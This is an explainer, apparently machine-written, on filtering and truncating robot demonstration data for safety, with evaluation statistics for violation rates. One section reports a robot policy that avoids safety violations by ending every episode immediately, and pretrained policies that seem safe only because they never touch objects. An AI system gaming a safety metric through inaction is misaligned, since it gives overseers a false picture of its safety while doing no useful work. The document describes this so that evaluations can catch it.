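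Bedi's explanation is that filtering by gripper timing separated the bad demonstrations by small differences, keeping those that dropped the bowl later and discarding some clean ones. The size of the selection made this worse, because only 16 demonstrations were clean and even a perfect ranking would have left 44 bad ones among the 60 selected. Every selection was therefore at least 73% bad, compared with 80% before filtering.

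AUROC also compares every clean demonstration with every bad one, while the filter's result depends only on which 20 rank lowest. A score that ranks 12 of the 16 clean demonstrations at the top and the other four at the bottom has an AUROC of 0.75, but the filter then discards four clean demonstrations and 16 bad ones, so the remaining data are still 80% bad. A score that ranks all 16 clean demonstrations above 24 of the bad ones and below the other 40 has an AUROC of only 0.375, but the filter then discards 20 bad demonstrations and no clean ones.

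It is still surprising that some policies succeeded 90% of the time after training on data that were at least 73% bad. The policy outputs a single gripper command for each observation, so a small change in the data may have made it keep the gripper closed instead of opening it. That could also explain why some scores varied so much between training runs.

If so, removing 20 demonstrations at random might sometimes have worked too, but Bedi didn't test that. The audit is good evidence that detection accuracy can mislead, but it doesn't help much in choosing which score to use.

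### Episode length

Four of the seven scores perfectly separated clean demonstrations from bad ones when given the full recordings, mostly because the recordings differed in length. Clean demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, when the bowl reached the plate, while bad ones ran to the 500-step limit. When Bedi scored only the first 324 steps of every recording, the isolation forest's AUROC fell from perfect to slightly worse than guessing.

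Human demonstrations have the same problem. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested a published smoothness score on 200 recordings of better and worse operators moving a can by remote control. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.952, but length alone reached 0.957 because the worse operators took about twice as long. Among 40 recordings of similar length, the smoothness score's AUROC dropped to 0.628. That figure is imprecise because only seven of the 40 came from worse operators, but the AUROC fell in the same way on a second task.

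In the worked example at the start, truncation shortens the 30 unsafe demonstrations to 140 steps and leaves the others at 200, so length alone identifies the unsafe ones. Any quality score that depends on length will partly measure whether a demonstration was truncated. A score that rewards short paths will rate the truncated demonstrations higher, and one based on task completion will rate them lower.

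An automatic quality filter run after unsafe demonstrations are truncated may discard the good beginnings that truncation was meant to save. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026), an earlier study with a simpler simulator, deliberately included recordings cut to about half their length as one of the defects for the scores to catch. It is safer to compute the scores before cutting, over the same stretch of every recording.

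The policy in that study also received a normalized time index as an input. If the software computes such an index from the length of the edited file, step 140 counts as the end of the task in a truncated recording but as 70% of the way through in a complete one. Computing the index before the cut avoids this.

### Filtering by task phase

If a defect affects only one phase of a task, scoring each phase separately might detect it better. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) tested this on three simulated pick-and-place tasks, again with 16 clean and 64 bad scripted demonstrations. Bedi divided each demonstration into approach, descent, lift and transport. For each phase, he ranked the demonstrations by the score that had led to the best policies in a preliminary search, then averaged the four rankings and kept the top 60.

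The table gives average success over five training runs.

| Filter | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% |
| One score for the whole demonstration | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| One score, applied within each phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| A different score for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |
| Clean demonstrations only | 93.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |

Choosing a different score for each phase was never the best strategy, and it was the worst of the three filters on two tasks. Bedi's explanation is that averaging dilutes the signal. The gripper opens early only during the lift, so the rankings for the other three phases are mostly noise.

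Suppose the lift ranking always puts a clean demonstration 60 percentile points above a bad one, and the other three rankings are random. Averaging the four rankings cuts the expected lead to 15 points, and noise from the random rankings reverses the order about 20% of the time.

The averages make the result look more certain than it is. On Task 3, applying one score within each phase beat the phase-specific scores by 25 points on average, but the two were within 7 points in three of the five runs. On Task 2, individual runs of the same filter ranged from 0% to 100%. In the published selections, every phase also had the same best score on two of the three tasks, although Bedi says that no phase had the same best score on any two.

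Bedi used phases to choose whole demonstrations. The study didn't test deleting only the faulty phase, which is what GiB does, so its negative result is not evidence against removing segments.

### Learning from rollouts which demonstrations to drop

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Demo-SCORE, a method that uses the policy's own results to judge the demonstrations. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs versions of it saved at several points in training. A small classifier then learns to predict from the robot's state whether a rollout will succeed. To avoid overfitting to one version's behavior, the method selects the classifier that works best on rollouts from another version. It then averages the classifier's predictions over each demonstration and drops the demonstrations with a below-average predicted chance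 of success.

Demo-SCORE looks for techniques that the robot can't reliably copy, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its head. All of the original demonstrations were successful, even those that used these techniques.

Filtering raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4% on a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, with a mixture of human and scripted demonstrations. It raised success from 58.3% to 90.8% on a two-armed insertion task with only scripted demonstrations. On four tasks with real arms and human demonstrations, gains ranged from 15 to 40 percentage points and averaged almost 30, with 30 trials per policy. Chen and colleagues didn't compare these results with random removal.

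The gains require robot time. Each real task needed 100 or 125 rollouts to train and check the classifier, plus a few more to find suitable versions of the policy. Filtering the spoon task's 40 demonstrations took 125 rollouts, or about two hours if each takes a minute including resetting the scene. Some of this work may be necessary anyway to evaluate the policy. In simulation, 80 rollouts were nearly as effective as 400.

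The more serious drawback for safety is that the robot has to run the unfiltered policy. Someone could train the classifier on safety violations instead of task failures, but only where those violations are harmless enough to allow. Rare violations would also provide too few examples. A policy that breaks a safety rule in 1% of rollouts would produce about one violation in 125 rollouts.

Demo-SCORE can filter either whole demonstrations or short chunks, and on the nut task filtering chunks worked about as well (93.4%). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reduce coverage. A demonstration that passes close to danger and recovers may resemble the failed rollouts and get a low score.

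### A fair comparison of the edits

A direct test would train policies on differently edited copies of one set of demonstrations. Each edit needs a control that removes the same amount of data without regard to safety. The next table applies this test to the worked example, in which harm occurs at step 160 in 30 of 100 demonstrations.

| Edit | Steps removed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
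| Whole-trajectory filtering | 6,000 | Drop 30 random demonstrations |
| Truncation, 10-step margin | 1,500 | Cut 30 random demonstrations after step 150 |
| Truncation, 20-step margin | 1,800 | Cut 30 random demonstrations after step 140 |
| Truncation, 40-step margin | 2,400 | Cut 30 random demonstrations after step 120 |
| Segment removal | 900 | Delete steps 141–170 from 30 random demonstrations |

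The truncation controls lose as many late steps as the real edits, but on average 30% of the recordings that continue are still unsafe. If truncation produces a safer policy than its control, the improvement comes from which endings it removed. If both policies do equally badly at the end of the task, the loss of late data is probably the cause.

Size-matched controls, which Haroon and Fleming also used, can change the conclusion about whether a filter helped. Bassi filtered 3,900 machine-generated demonstrations of moving a can, 18% of which were successful. One published score measures how far a motion strays from a smoothed copy of itself. Training on the half that this score rated best gave a policy that succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for a random half. Successful demonstrations contained a large, decisive reach, while many failures hovered in place and so looked smoother.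 *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also reports that intuitive quality measures sometimes do worse than random selection.

Every policy should get the same number of training updates, since a policy trained on a smaller dataset otherwise gets fewer. The engineer should also choose the truncation margin on separate runs, because the best of several margins will look better than it is if the engineer uses the same rollouts to choose and evaluate it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, chose SCIZOR's thresholds partly by policy performance on two of the three datasets in their main results.

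Several training runs with different random seeds are essential. With five seeds, Bassi found that every score he tested seemed to do worse than no filtering. With ten, the evidence against two of the four largely disappeared. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then $n$ seeds with $m$ rollouts each give an average with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}},$$

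where $p$ is the success rate. With $\sigma$ at 10 points and $p$ at 50%, three seeds with 100 rollouts each give a standard error of 6.5 points. Ten seeds with 30 rollouts each give 4.3 points for the same number of rollouts, although they require more training.

The test should also use the kind of policy the engineer plans to deploy. When Bassi kept the demonstrations with the least jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), an ordinary cloned policy did no better than one trained on randomly selected demonstrations. A diffusion policy trained on the low-jerk demonstrations succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 12% for random selection.

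### Violations, severity and task success

A policy that never moves usually breaks no safety rules. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "safe but useless" policy that avoids violations by ending every episode immediately. They therefore count an episode as a failure if the policy misses the goal or exceeds the safety budget.

Combining the two outcomes prevents this trick, but it also hides which one went wrong. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reports them separately. If $S_i$ is 1 when rollout $i$ completes the task and $V_i$ is 1 when it contains a violation, then

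$$\text{safe success}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i(1-V_i),\qquad \text{unsafe success}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_iV_i.$$

The violation rate is the average of $V_i$, including rollouts that fail. A motionless policy has a safe success rate of zero.

Inaction can make a policy look much safer than it is. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained robot policies on simulated household tasks. Without further training, the policies appeared safe in 78% to 83% of rollouts, but they often never touched anything. In rollouts where they engaged with an object, they broke a safety rule 30% to 54% of the time.

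Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations that were both safe and successful. $\pi_{0.5}$ engaged with objects in 84% of rollouts, up from 41%, and its violation rate in those rollouts fell from 54% to 21%. Multiplying these figures gives overall violation rates of about 22% before and 18% after, so the overall rate does not reflect most of the improvement.

A yes-or-no label treats a light touch the same as ten hard collisions, so a test should also report how often violations occur within a rollout and how severe they are. *SafeManip* (2026) counts violations per safety-relevant event, such as a moment when the robot could have dropped something. Failed rollouts were about 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones by that measure. An edit that lowers task success may therefore also increase the risk at each event.

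Severity is harder to measure in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) cautions that its simulator smooths out brief, hard impacts, so the contact forces it reports may be inaccurate. These forces are probably still useful for comparing policies in the same simulator, but not for deciding whether an impact would injure someone. A combined number such as CARLA's driving score can't replace these separate measures.

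### Zero violations in 300 rollouts

Suppose a policy completes 300 independent rollouts without a violation. Its true violation rate may still be above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit for medical trials in which no patient has an adverse reaction, and the same formula applies here. If the violation rate is $p$, the chance of no violations in $n$ rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound

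$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Rollouts without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A policy with a violation rate of 1% would complete 300 rollouts without a violation about 5% of the time. A household robot with that rate that did the task 50 times a day would cause a violation every two days on average. A single violation in the 300 rollouts would raise the 95% upper bound on the violation rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

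Very low failure rates are impractical to establish this way. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that confirming an extremely strict reliability target would take about three billion runs without a failure.

The bound also requires independent rollouts. GS and colleagues start every simulated episode from a new random state and draw new random disturbances. Running 30 episodes from each of ten starting positions would give much less information than running one from each of 300. The bound applies only to the tested policy under the tested conditions. A policy trained on the same filtered data with a different seed might behave differently.

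Comparing two edits takes even more rollouts. An engineer needs about 2,300 rollouts for each edit, before allowing for differences between seeds, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level.

In a simulator, the engineer can reduce this number by starting some rollouts close to danger, for example as the car approaches the parked truck. If the rates there are 20% and 10%, about 200 rollouts per edit are enough. These rollouts test what the policy does near danger, but not how often it gets there, so the engineer also needs rollouts from normal starting positions.
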